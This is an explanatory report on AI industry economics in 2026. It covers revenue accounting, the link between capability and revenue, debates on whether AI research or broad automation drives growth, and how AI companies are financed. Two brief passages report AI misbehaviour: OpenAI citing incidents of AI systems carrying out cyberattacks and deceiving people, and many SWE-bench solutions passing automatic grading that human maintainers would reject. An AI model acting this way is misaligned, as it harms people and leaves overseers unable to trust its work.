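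The companies also count revenue differently, which caused public confusion in the autumn. In late September, news outlets put OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion. In October, documents for investors put it at about $50 billion, as Mills reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* cites an unnamed source who said the higher figure counted all sales through partners, to make OpenAI easier to compare with Anthropic. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* gives a different explanation: investors took an August figure of $40 billion and added the 70% growth that OpenAI had told them about. That gives $68 billion, the figure one television network had reported.

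Whichever account is right, the companies' revenues are not directly comparable. When a business buys Claude through a cloud marketplace, the cloud company keeps a fee, which Anthropic records as a cost rather than subtracting it from revenue. Its fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, equal to about a sixth of its revenue. If OpenAI subtracts such fees before reporting revenue, the gap between Anthropic's $17 billion and OpenAI's $10 billion in the third quarter exaggerates Anthropic's lead.

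### How much revenue a gain in capability brings

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed a rule of thumb that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI is Epoch AI's single score for a model's general ability, and it combines many benchmarks. If revenue rises by the same percentage with each point, that percentage is 10^(1/15) − 1, or about 17%.

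The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the rule implies that revenue grows about 8.6-fold a year, or 71% a quarter. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew more slowly in 2025, about 4.6-fold. In the first seven months of 2026 it grew 3.5-fold, as the rule implies. In the third quarter, both companies' revenue grew by only about 50%.

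The rule could help to estimate *ya* in the formula for the direct economic loops, where *ya* is the percentage by which output rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Suppose a tenfold gain in efficiency adds *P* points to a company's ECI score. By the rule, revenue then rises by a factor of 10^(*P*/15), so *ya* equals *P*/15. A gain of 15 points would make *ya* 1, and a gain of 7.5 points would make it 0.5, the threshold in the worked example.

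This works only if capability caused the revenue, and a correlation over a few years can't establish that. The best ECI score has risen in nearly a straight line, at 14 points a year, so revenue that grows tenfold for every 15 points also grows tenfold every 13 months. The data fit both descriptions equally well. Revenue would also correlate with anything else that grew steadily over the same period.

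AI companies' revenue can also grow through marketing and wider adoption, even when their models don't improve. Anthropic's spending on sales, marketing and partnerships rose from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because of fees to partners. Cloud companies offered Claude to their existing business customers, which would probably have raised sales even if the model had stayed the same. Customers also take time to find uses for a model and reorganise work around it, so some of the revenue in 2026 may come from capabilities that models already had in 2025.

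Revenue also pays for better models through the economic loop, so revenue and capability would be correlated even if customers cared little about quality.

Most of Anthropic's growth seems to have come from existing customers spending more. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spent about $900, after subtracting those who left. Revenue over the year to September 2026 was about 13 times the previous year's. If the two measures cover the same periods, existing customers account for roughly two thirds of the latest revenue. They may have spent more because Claude could do more for them, or because more of their employees had started using it.

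The rule may describe the leading companies' combined revenue reasonably well, but it's a poor guide to what a particular company will earn from its next model. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026 gives a rough comparison. OpenAI's monthly revenue was approaching $2 billion at the end of 2025 and, judging by its reported loss and margin, averaged about $2.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Over about the same time, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew more than fivefold. The two companies' models were far too similar in general ability to explain this difference. Anthropic had a popular coding tool and mostly business customers, so a given gain in capability was probably worth much more to it.

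### Falling prices and switching customers

Customers pay extra for capability only while they can't get it more cheaply elsewhere. OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers. In October 2026 it also released GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs half as much as two other OpenAI models and handles high-volume work such as invoice processing and data entry. Customers may need only a certain standard of accuracy for this work, so once several models reach that standard, sellers compete on price.

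Open-weight models also put pressure on prices. Anyone can download and run them, so many hosting companies can offer the same model, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. If such models trail the best ones by six months, a frontier company has about six months to charge a premium for each new level of capability. After that, it needs a better model to keep its prices up.

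This weakens the link between capability and revenue, but it also pushes companies to keep spending on research. A company that stopped improving its models would probably see its revenue fall. The measured effect of capability on revenue therefore includes both sales that a company would have lost without improving its models and sales to people who want more AI.

Customers can switch AI providers fairly easily. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to use, and they can cut their spending at any time unless they have committed to a minimum. Those who buy through a cloud marketplace can often switch to a rival's model there. Anthropic has made some progress in keeping customers. More than half of those spending at least $100,000 now use both its developer platform and one of its own applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025.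 A company that has built its work around an application probably can't replace it as quickly as it can replace the model behind a piece of software.

Lower AI prices increase total spending only if use rises enough to outweigh them. After a 10% price cut, use must rise by about 11% to keep revenue the same. If use rises by 5%, revenue falls by 5.5%, and if it rises by 18%, revenue rises by about 6%. The usual reply to worries about falling prices is that cheaper AI leads people to use much more of it. OpenAI's revenue did grow by about 50% in a quarter when it was cutting prices, but it was also releasing new models and selling harder to businesses, so the price cuts may have had little to do with the growth.

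Higher revenue can leave less money for research, because every additional answer takes compute. Suppose a company sells 100 units at $1 each, and each costs $0.50 to serve. It has $50 left. If it lowers the price to $0.90 and sells 118 units, its revenue rises to $106.20, but serving customers costs $59, which leaves $47.20. At that price and sales volume, the company has more left than before only if it also reduces the cost per unit. Algorithmic progress can do that. At $0.45 per unit, the company would have $53.10 left.

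### Whether customers gain enough to keep paying

Businesses may pay for AI for a year or two because they expect it to help eventually or because their competitors are buying it, but they will need to see results to keep paying larger bills.

The evidence so far is mixed. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. A year earlier the share was 27%. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

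That flat share doesn't show that most customers are wasting their money. It counts companies and ignores the size of their gains, so it would stay at 37% even if the effect on profit had doubled at each of those companies. Small gains are also hard to find in a large company's accounts. Anthropic's larger customers spend an average of $2.2 million on Claude, which is about 0.2% of revenue for a business that takes in $1 billion. Even if that business gained twice what it paid, its accountants might not be able to separate the effect from everything else that changed that year. Still, the share would probably have risen if many recent adopters of AI were getting large benefits.

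The number of businesses using AI is growing much more slowly than AI companies' revenue. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of US firms using AI, measured by the same Census question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in three months. Most of the growth therefore comes from existing users using AI more. That leaves many firms still to adopt AI, but it also means current revenue depends heavily on a minority who have found ways to use a lot of it.

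Programming is a good place to look for benefits, since businesses writing software provide much of Anthropic's growth. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Much of the additional code apparently never reaches a user, perhaps because people still have to decide what to build, review the code and find someone who wants the software.

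An AI company that charges by use earns as much from code its customers never release as from code they sell. Its revenue can therefore rise well before customers benefit, and it could fall if they began to check which uses are worthwhile. Jacobs reports that some business customers are already resisting usage-based prices and asking for clearer returns.

A 30% rise in releases could still be worth more than the tools cost. An employer who pays a programmer $150,000 a year might pay $10,000 for tools that make the programmer 30% more productive. At that salary the gain would be worth about $45,000, so the employer could pay much more for the tools. They would be worth less to the employer if nobody used the additional releases.

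### The wider economy

If AI made its customers much more productive, the effect should eventually appear in national statistics. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* follows 12 indicators of whether the US economy is approaching explosive growth driven by AI. In June 2026, seven were neutral, three gave mild evidence and two strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff".

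For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data from before 2020, typically starting in 1997. It then simulates the range of likely values if the indicator had stayed at its 2010 level on that trend. A recent value counts as mild evidence if it is at or above the 80th percentile of the simulated values, and as strong evidence if it is at or above the 95th. If nothing had changed, each indicator would have a 20% chance of reaching at least the mild category, so about two or three of the 12 would be expected to reach it, but five did.

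That excess is weak evidence for an effect of AI. The two indicators in the strong category are the share of income going to owners of capital and the share of companies' fixed assets made up of software and research. Both have been rising since long before the current AI boom, and the lab deliberately counts such trends as evidence. The mild category contains electricity generation and two measures of investment in computing equipment and software. Like GDP, these could rise simply because companies are building data centres.

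The indicators closest to what customers gain are growth in output, output per hour worked and total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that additional labour and capital don't explain. All three were neutral. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is still only about a thousandth of world output, so even if customers gained $3 for every dollar they paid, the total gain would be about 0.3% of world output. Spread over several years, that would be hard to detect in national statistics. The neutral readings are therefore compatible with customers getting good value, but much harder to reconcile with AI already raising output across the economy fast enough to pay for its own continued growth.

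## Whether AI's weaknesses outside research hold the loop back

Programming provided much of Anthropic's growth in 2026, while most businesses could identify little effect of AI on their profits. A model can be excellent at writing code but poor at running a sales team, and it might stay that way for years. How much this matters for the loop depends on which skills AI research needs and which ones customers will pay for.

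### Narrow and broad capability

The main condition for self-sustaining acceleration treats capability as a single quantity that both helps research and earns money. In another version of the model, Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow from broad capability, and only narrow capability, the kind that helps to improve AI, feeds back into research. With compute held fixed, algorithmic progress therefore accelerates by itself when

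*s* + *ra* > 1

where *r* and *a* now refer to narrow capability alone. Broad capability doesn't appear in the condition, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI became hardly more useful to a hospital or a law firm.

Broad capability accelerates too only if better algorithms keep raising it. Call the percentage by which it rises, when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, the pass-through. The pass-through may itself change as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use the term superelasticity for the percentage change in the pass-through with each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency. Broad capability then accelerates when

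*s* + *ra* + superelasticity > 1

The growth rate of broad capability equals the pass-through times the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose *s* + *ra* is 1.2, so that each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 15%. If the superelasticity is −0.3, each doubling also cuts the pass-through by about 19%. The growth rate of broad capability then falls by about 7% per doubling, even though the algorithms are improving faster and faster.

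Cunningham and colleagues think the superelasticity could well be negative, because AI might surpass people at optimising algorithms while a lack of data holds it back elsewhere. They estimate that a similar term for overall capability is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen in nearly a straight line with each tenfold increase in training compute. But the index could keep rising steadily even if AI made little progress on work that no benchmark covers. They think narrow capability is more likely than broad capability to accelerate in the near term.

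### Two invented companies

Suppose two AI companies each spend $20 billion a year. One has an AI that does most of its research but is poor at nearly everything else, so it brings in only $2 billion a year. The other has an AI that handles customer service and bookkeeping and brings in $25 billion a year but is useless for research.

The research company needs $18 billion a year from investors just to keep operating. If its core loop has a strength of 0.8 and its elasticity of revenue to capability is 0.1, the economic loops add only 0.1, for a total of 0.9, with the other elasticities unchanged from the earlier worked example. This feedback multiplies any growth from outside by ten, but nearly all the money for that growth has to come from investors. Even if the core loop were above 1, so that progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, the company would still have to pay for the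 chips and electricity while its AI improved. Its investors would be betting that skill at research eventually leads to something customers want.

The sales company can pay for larger models and more experiments out of its own revenue. Its core loop is zero because its AI can't do research, so buying inference compute for research gains it nothing. Suppose the elasticity of its revenue to capability is 0.8, and the elasticity of capability is 0.6 to training compute and data together and 0.3 to experimental compute. The total is then 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.3), or 0.72. If hiring more researchers would raise capability by 3% a year on its own, reinvestment raises that to almost 11%. Progress slows once the company runs out of researchers to hire. It could keep up the pace without more hiring only if its revenue elasticity were above about 1.1, because revenue from each model would then pay for a sufficiently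 larger successor.

A company whose AI writes good code falls somewhere between these two.

### The case that ordinary work matters more than research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute many AI executives' expectation that AI will change the world mainly by doing research in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They first argue that little of past growth came from research. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, research by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points to annual US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research added about as much. Together, the two account for about a fifth of the growth in output per hour of work, which was about 1.9% a year. Additional machines and buildings account for about half of the growth, and better management, learning on the job and the spread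 of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

They also note that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on researchers' labour. An AI that could do any kind of work would therefore be worth far more outside research than in it, and the resulting, much larger economy could invest more in everything, including research.

The next premise is that firms capture little of the value of their own research, because competitors copy it and customers get much of the benefit. If so, a company would earn more by using its AI for ordinary work than for research.

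Their last premise is that research takes more than abstract reasoning. Of 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that reasoning alone would be enough for 6, but for only one of the five most important. The rest involve handling samples, operating equipment or directing other people. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will have taken over many routine jobs. They conclude that most AI revenue will come from broad automation and that progress will come mainly from more compute.

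If they are right, the economic loop depends heavily on AI being good at many kinds of work. Weaknesses in office or physical work would hold back revenue and so delay the automation of research.

The premise about capturing value is weaker for AI companies than for firms in general. An AI company that improves its own models can benefit by selling a better model, without selling the research itself, at least until its rivals catch up. The historical figures also cover all research in the United States, so they indicate little about how much an AI company gains from AI research. Medical science is an awkward comparison because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. Erdil and Barnett argue separately that, in AI research, a shortage of compute for experiments would stop a software loop early.

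### Replies, and what Erdil and Barnett did next

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, argues that AI research may be among the first remote jobs that AI takes over. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them would pay even if the AI was expensive to run. Mistakes matter less in research because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. Few regulations require a human to do the work. AI companies also know more about AI research than about any other job, and they have years of their own code to train on. The author considers this outcome more likely than not, but admits to having thought about the question less than Epoch's researchers.

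These reasons concern the order in which AI learns jobs, while Erdil and Barnett's figures concern how much each job is worth. Barnett made the same distinction when answering critics in the LessWrong discussion of the article. He restated the thesis as a claim about elasticities, saying that automating research alone would raise economic output by much less than automating labour broadly. That could be true even if AI took over AI research first. One critic replied that the order affects the value, because a company that builds 100,000 artificial researchers can then have them automate 100,000 other tasks.

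Programming is the most important complication for both sides. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) argues that because AI systems are software, an AI that programs well can do much of the work of building its successor. Clark co-founded Anthropic and has an interest in investors believing this. But the commercial half of the point doesn't depend on Clark's word. Businesses already pay large sums for AI that writes code, and an AI company can use the same model on its own experiments, so it doesn't have to choose between ordinary work and research.

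Erdil and Barnett have moved towards automating programming. They started Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu to build simulated workplaces in which AI companies train and grade their models. The company currently focuses on automating software engineering, and its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. This is compatible with their article, since software engineering is ordinary paid work as well as part of AI research. But the article advised AI companies to build systems that could browse the internet and use office software, and programming became a large market before those uses did.

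*How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) observed that AI already beat most human engineers on narrow coding tasks, but that engineers still had to supervise it very closely. Models have improved a great deal since May 2025 and now need less supervision. The gap the paper described, between doing a task and doing a job, is still the main reason to doubt that a model that programs well can do a researcher's job.

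### Why better research might not produce broader skills

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) gives a reason to expect that AI would not fix its other weaknesses even if it took over AI research. AI models get good at what they can practise, and for most work there is nothing to practise on. The internet holds a vast amount of code, but for most other jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. A model can read many articles about negotiating a deal without seeing the steps of a real negotiation. Reed suggests that AI is as poorly placed to learn most other work as it would be to learn programming if the internet had never existed.

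Reed argues that better algorithms, often proposed as a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, don't help when there are no relevant examples. Simulations have a similar problem, because their designers must already know what success looks like. Automatic grading can mislead even in programming. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems. For tasks that depend on what customers want, Reed argues that the data doesn't exist until someone offers customers a product and sees whether they buy it.

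If Reed is right, the hypothetical research company lacks both money and the data that would make its AI useful to customers. The sales company collects that data if its customers agree to share it. Revenue and broad capability would then grow together, and slow adoption by businesses would delay both.

Reed describes parts of the argument as a guess, and it would be undermined if automated researchers discovered how to make a model that keeps learning while it works, as a new employee does. Cunningham and colleagues mention this as a way for narrow progress to turn quickly into broad progress. Reed doubts that researchers could judge such a method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But a rough version could be enough to make the first deployments useful, and those would supply the problems.

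### Growth spurts

AI research includes both work that AI does well and work that it does badly. Anyone can check whether a program runs faster by timing it, but checking whether a new model design will still work at a thousand times the scale is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with research that is easy to check, which could cause a growth spurt that stalls once research that is harder to check dominates the cost.

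In their example of two necessary processes, with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂, overall efficiency *A* is given by

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Suppose AI improves only the second process, which is easy to check. This process also starts out far more expensive than the first, with an efficiency of 1 compared with 100 (both numbers are invented).

| Efficiency of the process AI improves | Overall efficiency | Gain from the last tenfold improvement |
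|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.2-fold |
| 100 | 50 | 5.5-fold |
| 1,000 | 91 | 1.8-fold |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1.1-fold |

The first two improvements raise overall efficiency about 50-fold, but the next two, which are just as large, together only double it. Overall efficiency can never exceed 100 while the other process stays the same, so someone extrapolating from the first two improvements would overestimate the later gains.

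Any acceleration ends even earlier. Suppose *s* is 0.2 for the process that AI improves, and a 1% gain in overall efficiency speeds up that process's improvement by 1.2% through better AI. In the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive for this case, the total starts at about 1.4, then falls to 1.2 after the first tenfold improvement and 0.3 after the second. The acceleration ends when the total drops below 1, which happens while the process is still the main cost.

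Some algorithms also have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip.

A stall of this kind would alarm investors, who might have paid for data centres expecting the spurt to last. The stall would end if AI learned to help with the other process, or if people improved that process without AI's help.

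### Weak links in the economy

Economists call the same reasoning "weak links" when they apply it to whole economies. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers calculate almost instantly, but people still have to decide what to calculate.

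Jones and Tonetti (2026) work out how much this could matter in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Their key quantity is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential, and an unlimited supply of one still leaves output finite. When it is 1/2, the formula for output has the same form as the one for the two processes above.

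They first suppose that machines become infinitely productive at everything software does today, which is about 2% of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/2, GDP rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.02), or by about 2%. They then suppose that machines become infinitely productive at half of all paid work, which is equal to a third of GDP. That raises GDP by 50% if the elasticity is 1/2 and by less than a fifth if it is 0.3, the value they prefer. If it is 3/4, GDP more than triples. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists have to estimate from past technologies.

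Their model also implies that when one kind of work becomes abundant, total spending on it falls, because its price falls faster than its use grows. If the supply of software rose tenfold, with an elasticity of 1/2 and competitive prices, total spending on software would fall by about 90%. AI companies are not in that position yet. They mostly sell help with work that programmers already do, and the number of software releases has risen by much less than the amount of code. But if a company and its rivals all became extremely good at one kind of work, the company couldn't rely on that work to fund it indefinitely.

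Jones and Tonetti also simulate future incomes. If machines across the economy keep improving at their historical rate relative to people, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and eventually take over every task, incomes become infinite around 2060. The draft is preliminary, and they measured how much work machines had taken over in the past by asking ChatGPT, a step they call heroic.

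Critics mostly object to the timing. In a post on a personal blog, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor cites growth of 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario but expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Both sides accept that growth could explode once machines do everything, but they disagree about how long the last human tasks will remain.

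In the economic loop, improvements in AI raise GDP only slightly until AI can do most kinds of work, because the tasks it does poorly limit total output. Those tasks limit the growth of a single AI company less.

### How uneven AI was in 2026

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks, covers only software. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher. The researcher had expected about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. The tasks also have clear goals, so the estimate doesn't show how long AI could work reliably in an accounts department or a warehouse.

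AI's ability also varies a lot within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AI can often complete very large software projects if the results are easy to check. Some of the evidence comes from demonstrations, which may show AI at its best. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the tests that AI companies publish with their new models. In these tests, AI generally beats people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but it solves few complex debugging problems. The companies run the tests themselves, and the results are hard to put on a common scale.

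Outside software, much of the evidence is informal. Reed notes that Claude can write persuasive advice about the board game Dominion but isn't great at the game. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will keep some jobs, including rewiring a renovated building and calming a patient with dementia at night. They offer no test results for this judgement about physical and personal work.

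Programmers, who use AI the most, have run into a different kind of limit. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) divides their work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. AI has sped up the building, but the other two stages are hard to automate. The essay treats software as a test case because AI is most capable there, companies have adopted it quickly and regulation hardly interferes. If these stages limit AI's effect even in software, they will probably limit it more in other fields. But AI companies have earned tens of billions of dollars from speeding up one stage of the work, so they evidently can sell a product without automating a whole job.

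### How far programming could carry the loop

AI doesn't have to be good at many kinds of work for the loop to start, because programming is useful for research and sells well. But programming alone may not sustain the loop for long. If software made up the same 2% of world output as it does of US GDP, it would be worth about $2 trillion a year. AI companies would capture only part of that. A 25% share would be $500 billion, nearly five times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026. If they grew 50% per quarter, roughly what both companies achieved in the third quarter, they would reach that level in about a year.

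That estimate is probably too low. It leaves out programmers who work for banks, shops and other businesses outside the software industry, and much of the two companies' current revenue comes from uses other than programming. But at that rate, doubling the limit would delay reaching it by less than six months. To keep growing as fast as they did in 2026, AI companies would soon need models that do other kinds of work well enough that people will pay for it.

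## Shares and debt: paying for AI before the revenue arrives

The second premise is that earnings and expected earnings bring in capital. In 2026, revenue from customers covered only part of what AI companies spent on chips and data centres. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, and in November it raised more than three times that from investors. Whether investors keep providing such sums depends on what they get in return and how much they could recover if revenue fell short.

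### Selling shares

A private company sells shares directly to a few large investors at a price they negotiate. Shares suit research because the company has no repayment date to meet if an idea fails or takes longer than planned. In March 2026 OpenAI raised about $110 billion this way at a valuation of about $850 billion, with Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank among the main investors, according to La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026). Buyers may have to wait years to resell their shares.

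A convertible note is a loan that the investor can exchange for shares on agreed terms. It suits a young company whose value is hard to judge, because the investor has a lender's claim if the company does badly and gains if it does well. Suppose someone lends $100 for a note that converts into ten shares, and the share price rises from $10 to $30. The note is then worth $300. If the company records its notes at current value, it reports a $200 loss, although it has paid nothing. When the investor converts, the debt disappears and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

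A company that lists on a stock exchange can sell shares to anyone, including pension funds and ordinary savers. Its first sale of shares to the public is called an initial public offering, or IPO. Listing gives it access to far more money than private investors can supply, but it then has to publish its results every quarter. Later it can sell more shares, either in one large offering or gradually at the market price.

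### Anthropic's reserves and its listing

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the middle of 2026. On 30 June it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, as Mint reported from its prospectus. Together these come to $131.7 billion, nearly as much as it had raised. By the company's own figures, its business had also begun to bring in cash, generating $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 after using up $1.5 billion in the first half of 2025.

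Anthropic nevertheless reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year, about five times its revenue. Most of the loss, $72.4 billion, came from revaluing convertible notes, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). The notes had become more valuable because investors now thought Anthropic was worth more, which increased the loss. The operating loss was only $693 million.

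Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share. The sale raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest IPO on record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company received about $79.4 billion for new shares, and existing shareholders received the other $2 billion for shares they sold.

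Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) lists $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from the chipmaker AMD, $1 billion each from Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron, and $500 million from TSMC. Anthropic expected to receive $104.8 billion from the two sales after fees.

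That plus the June reserves would come to about $237 billion, not counting what the company earned or spent in between. Anthropic had $70.7 billion in compute and infrastructure payments due in the 12 months after September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). The $237 billion would cover those payments more than three times over, but Anthropic's total commitments of $900.9 billion are almost four times that sum.

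The share price determined how much of the company Anthropic had to give up for this money. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others could still receive. The new shares made up about 7% of that total. At half the price, Anthropic would have had to give up about 13% to raise the same amount.

Investors had expected to pay more. In early October, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). After technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, they were discussing $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. Two weeks later, Anthropic sold its shares above the $70 to $78 range it had first proposed. Doubts about AI shares had therefore made it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, but had not prevented it from doing so.

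### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own IPO in June 2026. By the end of that month it was considering a delay until 2027 to hold out for a $1 trillion valuation, Dina reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026). OpenAI announced a delay in September but gave a different reason, saying that an IPO would not be prudent after several incidents in which AI systems had carried out cyberattacks and deceived people.

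OpenAI also had trouble raising money privately. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had lowered the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because too few investors were interested, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had found $11 billion of that by early December, according to press reports summarised in NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). Even the lower valuation was almost 50% above March's, so investors who paid it were betting on much more growth.

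OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The 2026 figure is about 80% higher than the company forecast in February. The 2027 figure assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion. If revenue only doubled to about $70 billion and costs stayed as planned, OpenAI would use up about $75 billion in 2027. The $110 billion from the March round would cover the $85 billion forecast for the two years, but not the roughly $120 billion OpenAI would need if revenue only doubled.

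The need to satisfy investors has already affected OpenAI's plans. NTV reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees in early December that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months, because a listed company faces closer scrutiny. This target could shift money away from longer-term research. It could also favour automated programming tools, which bring in revenue quickly and help with research.

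### Meta's share sale

Meta had long paid for its investments with its advertising profits. In the third quarter of 2026 its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) was −$2.12 billion, down from $10.63 billion a year earlier and negative for the first time in over a decade. Within days Meta announced plans to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares, according to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026).

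Meta offered only $37.5 billion of that in October, with $25 billion in ordinary shares at $625 each and $12.5 billion in preferred shares that later convert into ordinary ones. The buyers of the ordinary shares agreed on a price, but Meta can wait until November 2027 to hand over the shares and collect the money, according to CoinGape's *Meta Announces $35 Billion Stock Offering to Fund AI Infrastructure Expansion* (2026). Meta hopes to raise the other $60 billion gradually from early 2027 but has no agreement with buyers yet.

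Meta could have covered its $2 billion shortfall without a $97.5 billion share offering, since it had $82.45 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. But it also had $80.92 billion of long-term debt and about $825 billion of future spending commitments. Meta said in a filing that it might need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). Selling shares lets it build without adding fixed repayments, and probably makes it easier to borrow later. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had increased its own share offerings to $84.75 billion in June.

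### Bonds, special-purpose vehicles and chip leases

A corporate bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company pays fixed interest and returns the principal on a set date. Most large companies pledge no particular asset, so bondholders rely on the company's overall earnings. Bonds therefore suit a business with steady profits, even if it spends the money on something risky. Alphabet borrowed $32 billion in one offering in February 2026.

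A company can keep a project's debt out of its own accounts by using a special-purpose vehicle, or SPV. Hindustan Times' *The AI industry’s gigantic debts are making investors nervous* (2026), an article from *The Economist*, describes one that Meta set up for ten data centres in El Paso, Texas. Meta owns 20% of the SPV and the asset manager BlackRock owns 80%. The SPV borrowed $13 billion in August to build the campus, and Meta has agreed to rent it for 20 years. Lenders are repaid from Meta's rent, so rating agencies rate the debt only one notch below Meta's own. Meta doesn't owe the loan itself, but its commitment to pay the rent is almost as binding.

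In a chip lease, a financier buys the chips, often with money borrowed against them, and rents them to the AI company. Leases suit companies that want control of chips without paying for them upfront. An affiliate of the investment firm Apollo agreed to buy chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, with total principal payments of about $40 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly negotiating similar deals.

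Chips are worse collateral than buildings because better chips replace them within a few years. Suppose a company borrows $9 billion to buy $10 billion of chips and repays the loan in equal parts over five years, while the chips lose 30% of their value every year.

| End of year | Value of the chips | Loan still owed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 billion | $9.0 billion |
| 1 | $7.0 billion | $7.2 billion |
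| 2 | $4.9 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 3 | $3.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 4 | $2.4 billion | $1.8 billion |

If the borrower defaulted after one, two or three years, selling the chips wouldn't repay the loan. These numbers are invented, and a shortage can make old chips more valuable. The cloud company CoreWeave said that rents for two older generations of Nvidia chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter of 2026 (Gulf News, *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast*, 2026). But lenders need collateral most when borrowers are failing, and many AI companies would probably fail when demand for chips was falling.

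Suppliers can also help finance their customers by lending to them, buying their shares or guaranteeing their debts. Nvidia has agreed to cover as much as $300 billion of debt if customers who borrowed to buy its chips can't repay. Guarantees suit customers whose credit is too weak for them to borrow on their own.

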